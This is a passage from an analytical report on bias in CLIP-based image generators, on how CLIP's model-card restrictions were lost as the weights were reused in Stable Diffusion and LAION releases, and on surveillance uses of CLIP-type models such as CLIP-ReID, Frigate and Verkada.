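Most of the skew that Seshadri and colleagues measured was thus already in the training pictures. This limits how much bias CLIP's text encoder could have added on average, but some amplification remained for ordinary short prompts, where one would expect the encoder to matter most. Seshadri and colleagues state that they cannot separate CLIP's contribution from the rest. They also used CLIP itself to classify gender, which is circular. They defend this by citing its accuracy of over 95 per cent on FairFace, which makes the circularity less serious than in a count by race. Small changes of wording also made a large difference. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney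 at work" produced mostly women.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured the data on a much larger scale in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in the dataset. In a linear fit, how often men and women appeared in pictures with particular captions predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion models.

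That result suggests a common cause. If CLIP and a generator's denoiser are trained on similar web data, their biases will resemble each other even if neither influences the other. A correlation between bias in CLIP and bias in pictures is therefore weak evidence that one produced the other. The correlation also doesn't show whether the data affected the pictures directly, through the text encoder, or both.

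### Changing the encoder

Stable Diffusion 2 replaced OpenAI's text encoder with an OpenCLIP one, but its developers also trained a new denoiser on differently filtered data, so comparing it with version 1.4 doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Luccioni and colleagues found version 2's pictures less diverse than those of version 1.4. The encoder may have contributed, since Girrbach and colleagues cite research that found stronger gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP than in OpenAI's model.

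Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular generators that other developers had derived from Stable Diffusion models. The diversity of the people in their images varied with each generator's additional training. Derived models often keep the original text encoder, so this suggests that the encoder alone does not determine who appears, although some developers may have adjusted it too.

More recent studies edit the text encoder or its vectors without changing the denoiser. *LightFair* (2025) first measures whether CLIP's vector for an occupation lies closer to the average picture of a man or of a woman, and by how much. Across 80 occupations, with 500 generated pictures each, a larger difference was associated with stronger gender bias in the pictures. *LightFair* then slightly adjusts CLIP's text encoder to make the two distances equal, and reports that this reduces the bias. To protect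 picture quality, it uses the adjusted encoder only in the later denoising steps.

*LightFair* concludes that the text encoder introduces bias and the denoiser amplifies it. The adjustment shows that a developer can reduce bias by editing the encoder, but not that the bias came from the encoder. Adding the word "female" to half of the prompts would also produce more women, even if the encoder were neutral and the entire skew came from the training pictures. The evidence for amplification is weaker still, because it compares distances between text vectors with distances between image vectors, which may not be on the same scale.

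*FAIRT2V* makes a similar inference for video, calling the text-conditioning pathway the primary source of demographic bias. With 100 videos per occupation, the shares of men and women closely followed the gender leanings of the text vectors, and explicit words such as "female" overrode those leanings. But the effect of explicit words shows only that the generator follows its prompt, and a common cause in the data could explain why the shares and the vectors agree.

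*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) applies the idea to FLUX.1. The method changes only CLIP's summary vector, using stored directions for two genders, four racial categories and their combinations, and leaves the T5 vectors unchanged. Researchers were thus still trying to correct bias through CLIP in a generator where it has only a small role.

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four CLIP-type models, including one that other researchers had modified to reduce bias, and found that reducing gender bias can significantly increase racial bias. The problem is not specific to OpenAI's weights. According to the survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), Wolfe and colleagues found evidence of sexual objectification in nine CLIP models trained on web data. A developer who replaces one such encoder with another may therefore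 keep much the same associations.

Friedrich and colleagues' remedy leaves CLIP unchanged. Their software steers each picture at random towards "female person" or "male person" during denoising, and uses the same text encoder to encode these instructions. For both the mostly female and the mostly male occupations, the median share of women moved to within 4 percentage points of 50%. A generator with a biased encoder evidently need not produce biased pictures if someone adds a correction.

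### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies trains the same generator twice with different text encoders. That would be the direct test, but it would require training a new denoiser for each encoder.

The encoders should differ in as little as possible. Comparing CLIP with T5 would mix up bias with size, architecture and type of training. A better pair would be two copies of CLIP with the same design, one trained on ordinary web captions and the other on pairs selected so that each occupation appears equally often with men and women. The researchers would also prepare an ordinary and a balanced set of pictures for the denoiser, without using CLIP to filter either. They would then train a denoiser for each of the four combinations and measure the skew B:

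| | Ordinary pictures | Balanced pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | $B_{11}$ | $B_{12}$ |
| Balanced encoder | $B_{21}$ | $B_{22}$ |

The average effect of the encoder is

$$E=\frac{(B_{11}-B_{21})+(B_{12}-B_{22})}{2}$$

and the effect of the pictures follows in the same way from the columns. If $B_{11}-B_{21}$ is much larger than $B_{12}-B_{22}$, a biased encoder does most of its harm when the pictures are biased too. Repeating each training run would show how much of a difference is chance. Generating pictures at several guidance strengths would test whether guidance amplifies the skew, and human judges or a classifier unrelated to CLIP could do the counting.

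Four small generators would cost far less to train than one commercial model. The result might not hold at full size, but the experiment would measure the encoder's effect directly.

### How well the card predicted the pictures

OpenAI tested which words CLIP matched to images of faces. Image generators do the reverse, producing faces from words, so the test results do not simply carry over to generated images.

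The crime labels show this well. In the FairFace test, CLIP gave them to 24.9 per cent of White faces and 16.4 per cent of Black ones. To turn these rates around, one can use Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{group}\mid\text{label})\propto P(\text{label}\mid\text{group})\,P(\text{group})$$

If the seven racial categories are equally large, about 24 per cent of the faces with a crime label are White and 16 per cent are Black. A developer who expected a generator to follow these figures would have predicted more images of White criminals than Black ones. Bianchi and colleagues' results for "a thug" and "a person stealing" suggest the opposite.

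OpenAI's figures depended on the list of labels, and a generator has no such list. Hamidieh and colleagues ran a test closer to generation, ranking FairFace photographs by their similarity to a single word. For "terrorist", CLIP returned mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men, which resembles what Stable Diffusion drew for the same word. This is a single example, and the test came after the generators were in use, but OpenAI could have run the same test in 2021 because it had both the photographs and the model.

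Other results from OpenAI's tests have no clear counterpart in the audits of generators. Auditors prompt a generator for doctors or poor people and count who appears, so they do not test whether it would depict Black people as animals. The high error rates for children came from a missing label, and a generator does not choose from a list of labels. Friedrich and colleagues found a different problem with age in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which drew mostly people who looked between 20 and 39 when prompted with various occupations.

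The tests on members of Congress better indicated which biases would appear in generated images, because generators later drew similar stereotypes about men's and women's occupations. But OpenAI reported the test results only in the research papers, not in the card.

The card's most accurate prediction was in its description of the training data, which OpenAI said best represents people who are younger, male and from more developed countries. Stable Diffusion's defaults have a similar skew, and not only in pictures of people. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for a front door without naming a place, 99 per cent of the pictures were closer to those for North America than to those for Asia or Africa. They measured this with CLIP too, but the sample pictures differ visibly, which supports the result. But OpenAI was describing CLIP's data, and Stable Diffusion's denoiser was trained on a different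 dataset, LAION's. The prediction held because both datasets came from the web, so it would also have held for a generator that did not use CLIP.

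## Did the warnings travel with the weights?

LAION copied OpenAI's description of out-of-scope uses into at least three of its OpenCLIP model cards. Stable Diffusion's developers named CLIP as part of their generator, but they neither repeated OpenAI's limits nor linked to the card that contained them. People who redistribute an encoder after that can pass it on with little more than a source, a licence and a file size.

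### LAION's OpenCLIP cards

LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14* lists "image generation guiding and conditioning" as a downstream use. A few lines later, under "Out-of-Scope Use", LAION repeats OpenAI's exclusion of any deployed use, commercial or not. The same two passages appear in LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16* and in its *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14*, which describes the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.

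The passages are compatible if "downstream use" means research. Someone who connects an OpenCLIP encoder to an experimental generator in a laboratory complies with both. But LAION had wider use in mind when it announced the models on 15 September 2022. It predicted "many applications", including guiding and conditioning, and suggested that a better CLIP would improve generators like Stable Diffusion, which had been public for less than a month. The announcement does not limit deployment.

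LAION also thanked Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for providing the processors to train ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14. Two months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 with ViT-H/14 as its encoder. Publishing a generator's weights may not be a deployed use of its encoder, but running a public service on those weights surely is. LAION had applied OpenAI's exclusion to a model trained on processors that an image-generation company supplied.

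LAION copied the exclusion without the evidence behind it and supplied no new evidence. It introduces the copied passage with the words "As per the OpenAI models" and leaves the rest almost untouched, including the statement that "our safety assessment" had shown a high need for task-specific testing, although that assessment was OpenAI's and concerned weights trained on OpenAI's private data. LAION's own evaluation section covers classification and retrieval, reports 76.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for ViT-g/14, and has reminders such as "TODO - more detail" where more results should be. The card has no section on bias. It omits the FairFace accuracy figures and the sentence about disparities by race and gender, and refers readers to the CLIP paper for possible social effects.

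LAION added a warning that fits its own weights better. In it, LAION describes the dataset, LAION-5B, as uncurated, recommends it for research, and advises against using it for "ready-to-go industrial products" while basic research on the safety of such models continues. A developer who knew nothing about OpenAI could still have learned from this that the people who trained the encoder did not consider its data ready for products.

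People still used the models in running software. In July 2026, Hugging Face counted 407,708 downloads of ViT-B/16 in the preceding month and listed 96 Spaces (apps hosted on its site) that use the model. Many Spaces are small demonstrations, and because the card does not define "deployed", readers cannot tell from it alone which of the 96 are out of scope.

A later OpenCLIP card, LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14 frozen xlm roberta large*, lists the same downstream uses, including image generation, but seems to have no out-of-scope section. The model is multilingual, so OpenAI's advice to keep to English would have been wrong for it. With ImageNet's labels translated, it classified 56 per cent of the pictures correctly in Italian, 53 per cent in Japanese and 55.7 per cent in Chinese. That may be why LAION left the section out, though the limits on deployment and surveillance had nothing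 to do with language.

LAION trained a new text encoder for the multilingual model but kept the image encoder from ViT-H/14 frozen. The two models therefore share an image encoder, yet one model's page excludes deployed use and the other's seems not to.

### How Stable Diffusion's cards describe CLIP

CompVis, a research group in Munich, published the first Stable Diffusion weights. In its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser write that the generator uses a "fixed, pretrained text encoder", CLIP ViT-L/14, and they link that name to the CLIP paper. The paper includes OpenAI's tests, but the exclusion of deployed use is in CLIP's model card.

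Rombach and Esser did borrow their misuse section from another card. They state in a note at the top that it comes from the card for DALL·E Mini, an independent open imitation of OpenAI's first DALL·E. The section covers demeaning pictures of people, impersonation, disinformation, sexual content shown to people who haven't agreed to see it, and similar harms.

It made sense to borrow the section from DALL·E Mini's card, because DALL·E Mini and Stable Diffusion both generate images from prompts and so share most of their misuses, whereas OpenAI wrote CLIP's card with classification in mind. But DALL·E Mini used a different text encoder, so its section could not cover what CLIP's encoder might add to Stable Diffusion, and Rombach and Esser wrote no passage on that.

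Stable Diffusion's model card sets a general limit much like OpenAI's. It says the model is "intended for research purposes only" and lists "applications in educational or creative tools" among the possible research areas. The notice users see before downloading the weights says they may "use the model commercially and/or as a service", provided they pass on the licence's restrictions. As with CLIP, the licence permits commercial use of what the card describes as a research model.

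The closest CompVis comes to a warning about components is its statement that the training data, LAION-5B, is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". In June 2026 the page still had this text and showed 69,003 downloads in the preceding month.

Stability AI reused much of this card for the next version. The misuse section of the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* is labeled as originally from DALL·E Mini's card, then used for version 1, and one that "applies in the same way" to version 2. A heading in the carbon emissions section still reads "Stable Diffusion v1". The text encoder had changed to OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, but the card links its name to OpenCLIP's code repository, not to the model card in which LAION excluded deployed use.

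Stability AI strengthened the warning about bias, adding that the generator "mirrors and exacerbates biases" so strongly that viewers need a warning whatever the prompt. But it removed the statement that LAION-5B is not fit for product use, and wrote that it had filtered the data with LAION's detector for explicit images "to partially mitigate" the problem. That detector and the aesthetic predictor that Stability AI used to choose training pictures both rely on CLIP, but the card includes none of CLIP's stated limits for selecting data or encoding prompts.

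By the third generation, most of the warnings were gone. Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card* names both of the generator's encoders and links each to a code repository. The front page of OpenAI's repository links to CLIP's model card, so a reader could reach the exclusion in two clicks. The long misuse list is gone, and the out-of-scope section is a single sentence stating that the model was not trained to represent people or events truthfully. The bias section, which had five sentences for version 1 and six for version 2, also has one: image generators "can also reinforce or exacerbate social biases".

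Stability AI's card still lists research as the only intended use. Near the top, it links to Clipdrop, a website where anyone could run the generator for free.

| Generator | CLIP part named in the card | Where the link leads | CLIP's limits repeated? | The card's own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Text encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP paper | No | Research only; misuse list from DALL·E Mini; dataset unfit for products without safeguards |
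| Stable Diffusion 2 | Text encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | OpenCLIP code | No | Research only; same misuse list; stronger warning about bias |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Two text encoders, one from OpenAI and one from OpenCLIP | Both code repositories | No | Research only; not for truthful depictions of people or events |
| DALL·E 3 | Image encoder in a filter for sexual content | No link | No | Safeguards around a product; no research-only limit |

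Each of these cards names CLIP, and a specialist would know where to find more about it. Someone who adopts a generator and reads only its card misses that information, and presumably most people who read a card at all go no further.

In *Missing mention of gender bias in Model Card*, a comment on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 page, the user trafagar reported that prompts for engineers and programmers produced mostly men, while prompts for nurses and secretaries produced mostly women. The user argued that Stable Diffusion's card should mention gender because it already discussed culture and race. The only reply blamed humanity and the media it produces. OpenAI had mentioned gender disparities in CLIP's card. Those disparities concerned labels for photographs, but they would have been a reason for Stable Diffusion's developers to test for gender bias before writing their own section on bias.

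### OpenAI's cards for its own generators

OpenAI could pass on CLIP's stated limits more easily than anyone else, because it had written them. For DALL·E 2, which generates images from CLIP's image vectors, it published a system card, a document about a whole product and its safeguards. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* quotes a passage in which OpenAI traces stereotyped and demeaning output to biases in the training data "and the way in which the model is trained". The quoted phrase could include the use of a frozen CLIP, but only readers who already knew the architecture could take it that way.

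OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) mentions CLIP once, when describing a classifier OpenAI built to catch sexual pictures before customers see them. The classifier combines a frozen CLIP image encoder with a small network that turns CLIP's vector into a safety score. The text has only the word "clip" in brackets where one would expect a reference. The reference list includes Mitchell and colleagues' paper on model cards, but neither the CLIP paper nor CLIP's model card.

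This is a deployed use of CLIP in a commercial product, and OpenAI did much of what it had asked of others in CLIP's card. The task was narrow, the categories were fixed, and OpenAI tested the classifier on several sets of pictures. One set held 64 unacceptable pictures, many of them objectionable only in a small area. The first version caught one of them (1.6 per cent). OpenAI then cleaned the training labels, trained on ordinary pictures with a sexual image pasted into one region, and had the classifier examine three crops of each picture. The final version caught 50 (78.1 per cent). On another test set, the share of harmless pictures it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3 to 10.4 per cent.

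If OpenAI was objecting to "untested and unconstrained deployment", these results largely resolve that objection for this classifier. But OpenAI did not say so, and did not mention that CLIP's card placed such a use out of scope. Another company that wanted to build a similar filter could not tell from either document whether comparable tests would be enough.

OpenAI also doesn't break down the classifier's results by the gender or race of the people shown, so the tests leave out demographic bias, the problem for which CLIP was best known. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI notes that models of language and vision can tend to sexually objectify women and girls, and cites Wolfe and colleagues' study of CLIP models. It doesn't connect that finding with the CLIP encoder in its own filter, where the same bias could make the filter more likely to block pictures of women.

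OpenAI did write a card with reuse in mind for another model, the network that had compressed pictures into tokens for the first DALL·E. It released that network a month after CLIP and stated in the card that it intended the model for others "to use for training their own generative models". In CLIP's card, OpenAI neither invited people to build generators on CLIP nor advised them not to.

### What remains after repackaging

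People who download generators often want the weights in another format, or only one part of them, and others publish such copies. In *clip-G-14*, Remudl offers the larger of Stable Diffusion XL's two text encoders as a separate 1.29-gigabyte file. The page lists the file's format, size and source repository, a licence, and two generators that use the encoder. It does not cover intended use, languages or bias.

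Even the licence is uncertain. Remudl says the original licence applies and gives it as MIT, but the Stable Diffusion XL repository, which it names as the source, has a different licence that restricts use. The MIT label may come from the terms on which LAION first released the encoder. To settle this, or to find LAION's warnings, a user would have to trace the file back through Stability AI's package, whose card omits those warnings. Remudl's page showed only 14 downloads in a month, so it matters only as an example.

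A repackaged copy can keep the original text. Another user's copy of ViT-H/14 reproduces LAION's whole card, including the exclusion, though it too had very few downloads. Both uploaders could include a text page beside the weights, and the site didn't require either of them to copy the card.

Copies of complete generators tend to keep the generator's documentation or at least refer to it. Apple's conversion of Stable Diffusion 2.1 for its own devices, *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, repeats Stability AI's description of the text encoder and the statement that the model is for research only. lucid-dl's *stable-diffusion-v1* records that the conversion matches the source numerically and that its licence is "inherited from the original weights". The card for *sd1.4 text*, a specialised version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a research project by Murdock Aubry and James Bona-Landry, refers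 to "the same limitations as the base Stable Diffusion model" without listing them. All three refer back to the generator, whose documentation had already omitted CLIP's limits, so even a faithful copy cannot restore them.

The card for PLIP, a model for images of diseased tissue, repeats CLIP's exclusion of any deployed use. PLIP's developers made the model by training CLIP further on pathology images and their accompanying texts. They later added a section on model use to PLIP's card, crediting CLIP's card and linking to it. The section also repeats the demand for testing with a fixed list of classes and the advice to keep to English. It leaves out the paragraph on surveillance and facial recognition, which has little bearing on microscope slides.

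The copied text makes more sense in PLIP's card than it would have in Stable Diffusion's. PLIP still compares pictures with written labels, so a hospital considering it could test it on its own slides with a fixed list of tissue types. PLIP's developers also had good reason to read CLIP's card because they had changed CLIP itself, while Stable Diffusion's developers left the encoder unchanged and focused on the denoiser.

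### Is CLIP typical?

Larger counts suggest that missing or thinning documentation is common. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Many model builders would therefore have had few warnings to pass on, though CLIP's card was better than most in this respect.

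*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees among about 1.86 million models on the same site. Descendants' cards tended to be shorter than their parents' and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also changed, often in ways the parent's terms did not allow.

Stable Diffusion's cards fit that pattern only in part, because version 2 gained a stronger warning before the text shrank for XL. The family trees also follow models that developers adapted from other models. A generator that contains a frozen CLIP encoder is not an adaptation of CLIP, and its developers may list no parent. These counts can therefore miss the step where CLIP's stated limits disappeared, between the encoder's page and the first generator built around it.

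## Did the permanent exclusion of surveillance hold?

OpenAI placed surveillance uses of CLIP out of scope "always". It placed deployed use in general out of scope only "currently", so a company that runs CLIP in a product today can argue that the period has passed, but not if the product is for surveillance. Researchers still adapted OpenAI's weights to surveillance tasks. At least one camera company also sells a search tool built on a CLIP-type model, but there is no confirmed case of a commercial or police system that runs OpenAI's own weights.

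OpenAI wrote its card for its own model, so whether the card applies to a system depends on whose weights the system uses. Developers now also write "a CLIP model" for OpenCLIP weights and for models that other companies trained separately. LAION copied OpenAI's exclusions into several OpenCLIP cards, but a company that trains its own model can leave them out.

### Research on tracking people and detecting crimes

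Re-identification means finding the same person or vehicle in footage from cameras whose views don't overlap. In *CLIP-ReID*, Li, Sun and Li (2022) believed they were the first to use CLIP for this task. They started from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 models.

CLIP compares pictures with words, but re-identification datasets identify each person only by a number. Li and colleagues therefore had the software learn a description for each person by filling the gap in "A photo of a … person" with four vectors in place of words. In the first stage of training, both encoders stay frozen, and the software adjusts only these vectors until each sentence matches the pictures of one person.

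In the second stage, the sentences stay fixed and the image encoder learns. Apart from a small smoothing adjustment, the part of the training objective that uses the sentences is

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\log\frac{e^{v\cdot t_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{v\cdot t_k}}$$

Here v is the vector of a picture, $t_y$ is the vector of the sentence for the person it shows, and N is the number of people in the training set. This is CLIP's usual classification formula with people as the labels. Two further terms train the encoder to predict which person a picture shows and to place pictures of the same person closer together than pictures of different people. The finished system needs only the image encoder. It compares the vector of a new picture with stored vectors, so it can also search for people who were not in the training data.

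The hardest test was MSMT17, a dataset of 126,441 pictures of 4,101 people, taken by 15 cameras. In the table, rank-1 is the percentage of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision is high when all the pictures of that person appear near the top of the results.

| Method, using a vision transformer | Mean average precision | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline (TransReID), starting from ImageNet | 61.0 | 81.8 |
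| Ordinary training, starting from CLIP | 66.1 | 84.4 |
| Learned sentences, both stages at once | 68.9 | 85.9 |
| Learned sentences, two stages | 73.4 | 88.7 |
| The same, with camera information and overlapping image patches | 75.8 | 89.7 |

Li and colleagues credit CLIP's original training for the difference between the first two rows, although the two baselines also differ slightly in other ways. The gains in the later rows come from their method. On Market-1501, a smaller dataset on which earlier systems already did well, the two-stage method reached a mean average precision of 89.6, compared with 88.9 for the full TransReID system.

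They describe the task as detecting the same person or vehicle in "surveillance camera networks". They cite the CLIP paper but do not discuss OpenAI's model card or its exclusion of surveillance. Someone has since converted one of their trained models into a self-contained file, available for download on Hugging Face's *person_vit_clip_reid* page. The model turns a picture of a person into a list of 512 numbers that another program can use.

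Other researchers have used CLIP to look for unusual events in video. In *VadCLIP*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) name more powerful "intelligent video surveillance systems" as one application of their work. They kept both encoders of CLIP ViT-B/16 frozen and trained additional networks on top. The training labels, such as "fighting" or "shooting", applied to whole videos and did not mark when the event happened.

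One of these networks estimates how abnormal each frame is. Another part of the system compares the frames with CLIP's vectors for the labels. If $m_{ij}$ is the similarity between frame i and label j, the score of the whole video for that label is

$$S_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in \text{top-}K(j)}m_{ij}$$

The sum covers only the K frames that match the label best, so a fight lasting a few seconds can determine the label of a long video.

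On UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, VadCLIP scored 88.02 per cent, meaning it would rank a random abnormal frame above a random normal one about 88 per cent of the time. The best earlier method scored 87.58 per cent. Wu and colleagues gave every method the same CLIP image vectors to make the comparison fair, so these figures show little about how much CLIP itself contributed. VadCLIP scored only 6.68 out of 100 when it also had to name the event and mark when it began and ended. Almost all frames from a real camera are normal, so even the 88.02 per cent score could mean many more false alarms than true ones.

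Like Li and colleagues, they do not mention the card. It is debatable whether either project went against it. OpenAI named researchers as CLIP's main intended users, and its own staff had tested CLIP on security footage. But those tests measured what CLIP could already do, while the later projects made it better at surveillance tasks. OpenAI excluded "certain use cases" without listing them and made no exception for research. One can reasonably argue that an experiment on a public dataset is not yet surveillance. That argument is weaker for a trained model that anyone can download and connect to a camera.

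### Text search in Frigate

Frigate is open-source software that records video from security cameras and detects objects in it on the owner's computer. In Frigate's *Semantic Search for Events*, a contributor proposed a free-text search box and suggested CLIP ViT-B/32 or ResNet-50 as the default model. The feature entered the development code on 29 August 2024 (Frigate, *NVR with realtime local object detection for IP cameras*).

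Frigate's draft documentation, *Using Semantic Search*, named OpenAI's CLIP as the model for searching pictures. The software encoded a small picture of each person, car or other object it tracked. When the owner typed a description, the software encoded that too and looked for the pictures with the closest encodings. It downloaded the ViT-B/32 files, in a converted format, from a storage address labelled "lakera-clip" rather than from OpenAI.

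OpenAI's CLIP was in Frigate's development code for about six weeks, until the developers replaced it with a model from another company, Jina AI, on 9 October 2024. Version 0.15, which introduced the search to users generally, came after the switch, and the developers refer only to "a CLIP model" in its release notes. Some people may have run the development code before the switch, but the model's brief inclusion is weak evidence of any lasting deployment.

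The card doesn't seem to have prompted Frigate's switch to Jina's model. Frigate's *Use JinaAI models for embeddings* lists technical steps and does not mention OpenAI's exclusion of surveillance. Jina's model could also do the text comparisons that had required a second model, which would have been a practical reason to switch.

Frigate's developers did set a limit of their own. An owner can't have the software send an alert whenever a picture matches a phrase such as "person with a blue shirt". *Semantic Search*, in Frigate's current documentation, explains that the scores of right and wrong matches are often too close together for a reliable threshold. A person searching by hand can ignore the wrong results, but automatic alerts would include them.

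This is close to OpenAI's reason for restricting deployment in general, but it has little to do with the lack of norms and checks that led OpenAI to exclude surveillance. Frigate's developers suggest a workaround that would not supply those norms or checks. The owner uses text search to find three to five example pictures, then sets an alert for anything that looks similar. If the examples show one person in distinctive clothes, the alert becomes a crude way to re-identify that person.

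### Verkada and Flock

Verkada sells security cameras and the online service that manages them. In May 2024, it announced a test version of a plain-language search for people and vehicles (*Verkada AI-Powered Search Capabilities now in Beta*, Security Sales & Integration, 2024). Verkada explains in a June 2025 post, *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search*, that its cameras detect people and vehicles and crop pictures of them. A CLIP-type model encodes the pictures, and a purpose-built database finds those closest to a customer's query.

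This is a commercial surveillance product on any ordinary reading, but it is unclear whose weights it uses. In that post, Verkada calls the model "an open source version of a CLIP" model, which suggests OpenCLIP. At launch, Verkada described a publicly available model with several billion parameters. All of OpenAI's released CLIP models have fewer than one billion parameters, while the largest OpenCLIP models have more. But in an interview with the newsletter Cerebral Valley, Verkada described a feature from late 2023 that used one of OpenAI's models, "called CLIP".

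Verkada seems more likely to have used OpenCLIP, at least for the later version. It may have been crediting OpenAI only with the method when it spoke to Cerebral Valley, or it may have changed models. LAION copied OpenAI's text into the cards of some OpenCLIP models. If Verkada used one of those, the exclusion of surveillance still came with the weights, but as a statement by LAION.

Even engineers can be confused about whose model they are using. In Stack Overflow's *Why build your own vector DB* (2025), an engineer who had built a similar image search said it used a model that OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on two billion images. On The Stack Overflow Podcast, the same engineer said that OpenAI "never released the weights" and that open-source versions existed. OpenAI did release its weights, but it trained them on 400 million image-text pairs, so the figure of two billion suggests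 that the engineer was using OpenCLIP. Someone who thinks OpenAI never released a model has little reason to look for its model card.

Verkada has taken some precautions of its own. In a paper for customers, it promises an overview of how it moderates the search tool "with social responsibility, respect and anti-bias". This suggests the company saw a risk in what people might type, but it does not show how well the moderation works.

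Police in the United States can run similar searches with FreeForm, a tool from Flock Safety, which is best known for cameras that read number plates. When it introduced the tool, Flock Safety (2025) gave examples of vehicles, such as a "blue SUV with a racing stripe". 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People Not Cars* reports that officers also search for people, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras, and that some searches refer to a person's race or signs of political affiliation.

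FreeForm has no confirmed connection with CLIP, so it can't count as a breach of the card, but it shows how far plain-language search of cameras has spread. Flock operates in 49 US states, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. In *Flock FreeForm*, Flock Safety advertises the tool as working "without facial recognition". Searching for people by race and clothing is still surveillance, though the lack of facial recognition may matter under laws on biometric data.

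The security industry heard about CLIP's biases early. In August 2021, *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that CLIP might be unsuitable for facial recognition. The article gave the error rates from OpenAI's face tests but did not mention the model card. A reader could have concluded that a more accurate model would be acceptable, although OpenAI had excluded surveillance "regardless of performance".

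### OpenAI's prediction

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers expected CLIP to have little appeal for common surveillance tasks, partly because they had not designed it to locate objects in a picture. They worried more that CLIP "and similar models" would make niche surveillance uses possible, and Agarwal and colleagues mentioned video retrieval as an example.

None of the cases above contradicts the first expectation for facial recognition, where CLIP had done much worse than commercial products in OpenAI's celebrity test. But CLIP improved results in re-identification, even though that field already had large datasets and specialised models. OpenAI had mostly considered CLIP as a tool that needs no further training. Li and colleagues used it as the starting point for a specialised model, for which the existing datasets were an advantage.

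CLIP is a poor object detector, as OpenAI said, but some camera systems still use models of its type. Frigate and Verkada both find people and vehicles with other software first, then use a CLIP-type model only to search the resulting pictures.

The expectation about new uses was largely correct. A text search needs no labelled examples of blue shirts or racing stripes, and video retrieval became the clearest use of CLIP-type models in camera software. A simple version also takes little skill to build. *Semantic Video Frame Search Using OpenAI CLIP and Vector Database*, a tutorial from the cloud company Vultr, shows programmers how to search video frames with OpenAI's pretrained model, though the tutorial is not about surveillance. Its first version takes about six seconds per search, and it then uses a ready-made database to fix the delay.

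A system for thousands of cameras is still hard to build. The engineer interviewed by Stack Overflow called the processing pipeline "a big challenge", and Verkada had to develop its own database. "Niche" also turned out to be the wrong word, because even if a single query is unusual, a company can sell the same search box to every customer with cameras.

OpenAI's researchers had included "similar models" in their forecast, but the model card covered only CLIP. One code change took Frigate outside the card's exclusion, and its users could still search their cameras the same way.

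## Why did the card not bind, and was it meant to?

CLIP's model card had no legal force, and the MIT licence permitted the uses that OpenAI advised against in the card. The card could still influence developers who read it, but they first had to work out whether OpenAI's phrase "any deployed use case of the model" included a frozen text encoder inside a public image generator.

### What counts as a deployed use

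Taken literally, the phrase covers every public service that runs Stable Diffusion 1, because the service runs CLIP's text encoder on each prompt and "any" allows no exception for components.

OpenAI very likely meant the card to cover the text encoder on its own, even though the card describes the model as two encoders trained together. If the card covered only the pair, developers could avoid it by deleting half the weights. OpenAI's permanent exclusion of surveillance would then not apply to the person-tracking system that Li and colleagues built from CLIP, which needs only the image encoder once its training is finished.

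A better objection is that the exclusion seems to serve no purpose for image generators. OpenAI justified it by pointing to how much CLIP's performance varied with the list of labels, and a generator gives its text encoder no such list.

This overlooks the word "especially". OpenAI wrote that its assessment had shown a need for task-specific testing, "especially given the variability" across lists of labels. The word makes the lists the leading example of a wider problem, that results on one task are a poor guide to results on another. The problem is worst for image generation, because OpenAI had reported no tests of CLIP on it. OpenAI also advised thorough testing before uses short of deployment, such as image search in a confined setting, so a public generator would presumably need at least as much.

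The readings give different answers for different parts of a public service:

| Use | Literal reading | If only lists of labels matter | If any untested task matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder in a generator | Out of scope | In scope | Out of scope until tested |
| App that draws by CLIP guidance | Out of scope | In scope | Out of scope until tested |
| Safety checker with a fixed list of concepts | Out of scope | Out of scope until tested | Out of scope until tested |

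The last column also resolves an apparent contradiction in the card. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that anyone who wants to deploy models like CLIP must "first" study them in their specific context, which implies that deployment can follow. Further down, it excluded all deployment. The two passages are consistent if "currently" in the exclusion refers to January 2021, when nobody had yet studied CLIP in the context of any product. A developer who later did so could reasonably treat the exclusion as lifted for that product.

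This is the most sensible reading, though OpenAI never confirmed it. OpenAI's page still had the word "currently" in August 2026, more than five and a half years after the card's date.

### A warning attached to free weights

One can argue that the card failed because OpenAI left the difficult work to others. The company identified the risks, published the weights under a licence that allowed almost any use, and told users to do the testing. Many of those users had less money and expertise than OpenAI, and none had its training data.

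Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, cite Helen Nissenbaum's observation that software vendors in the mid-1990s demanded strong property rights in their products while denying responsibility for what the products did. They say companies that now sell AI as an online service do much the same. OpenAI was more generous with CLIP, since it let others copy and change the files, but the licence still disclaims all warranties.

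A developer who only wants to know what is legally allowed does not need to read the card. Roboflow, which sells computer vision tools, answers that question by telling developers they can keep related code private "while deploying commercially".

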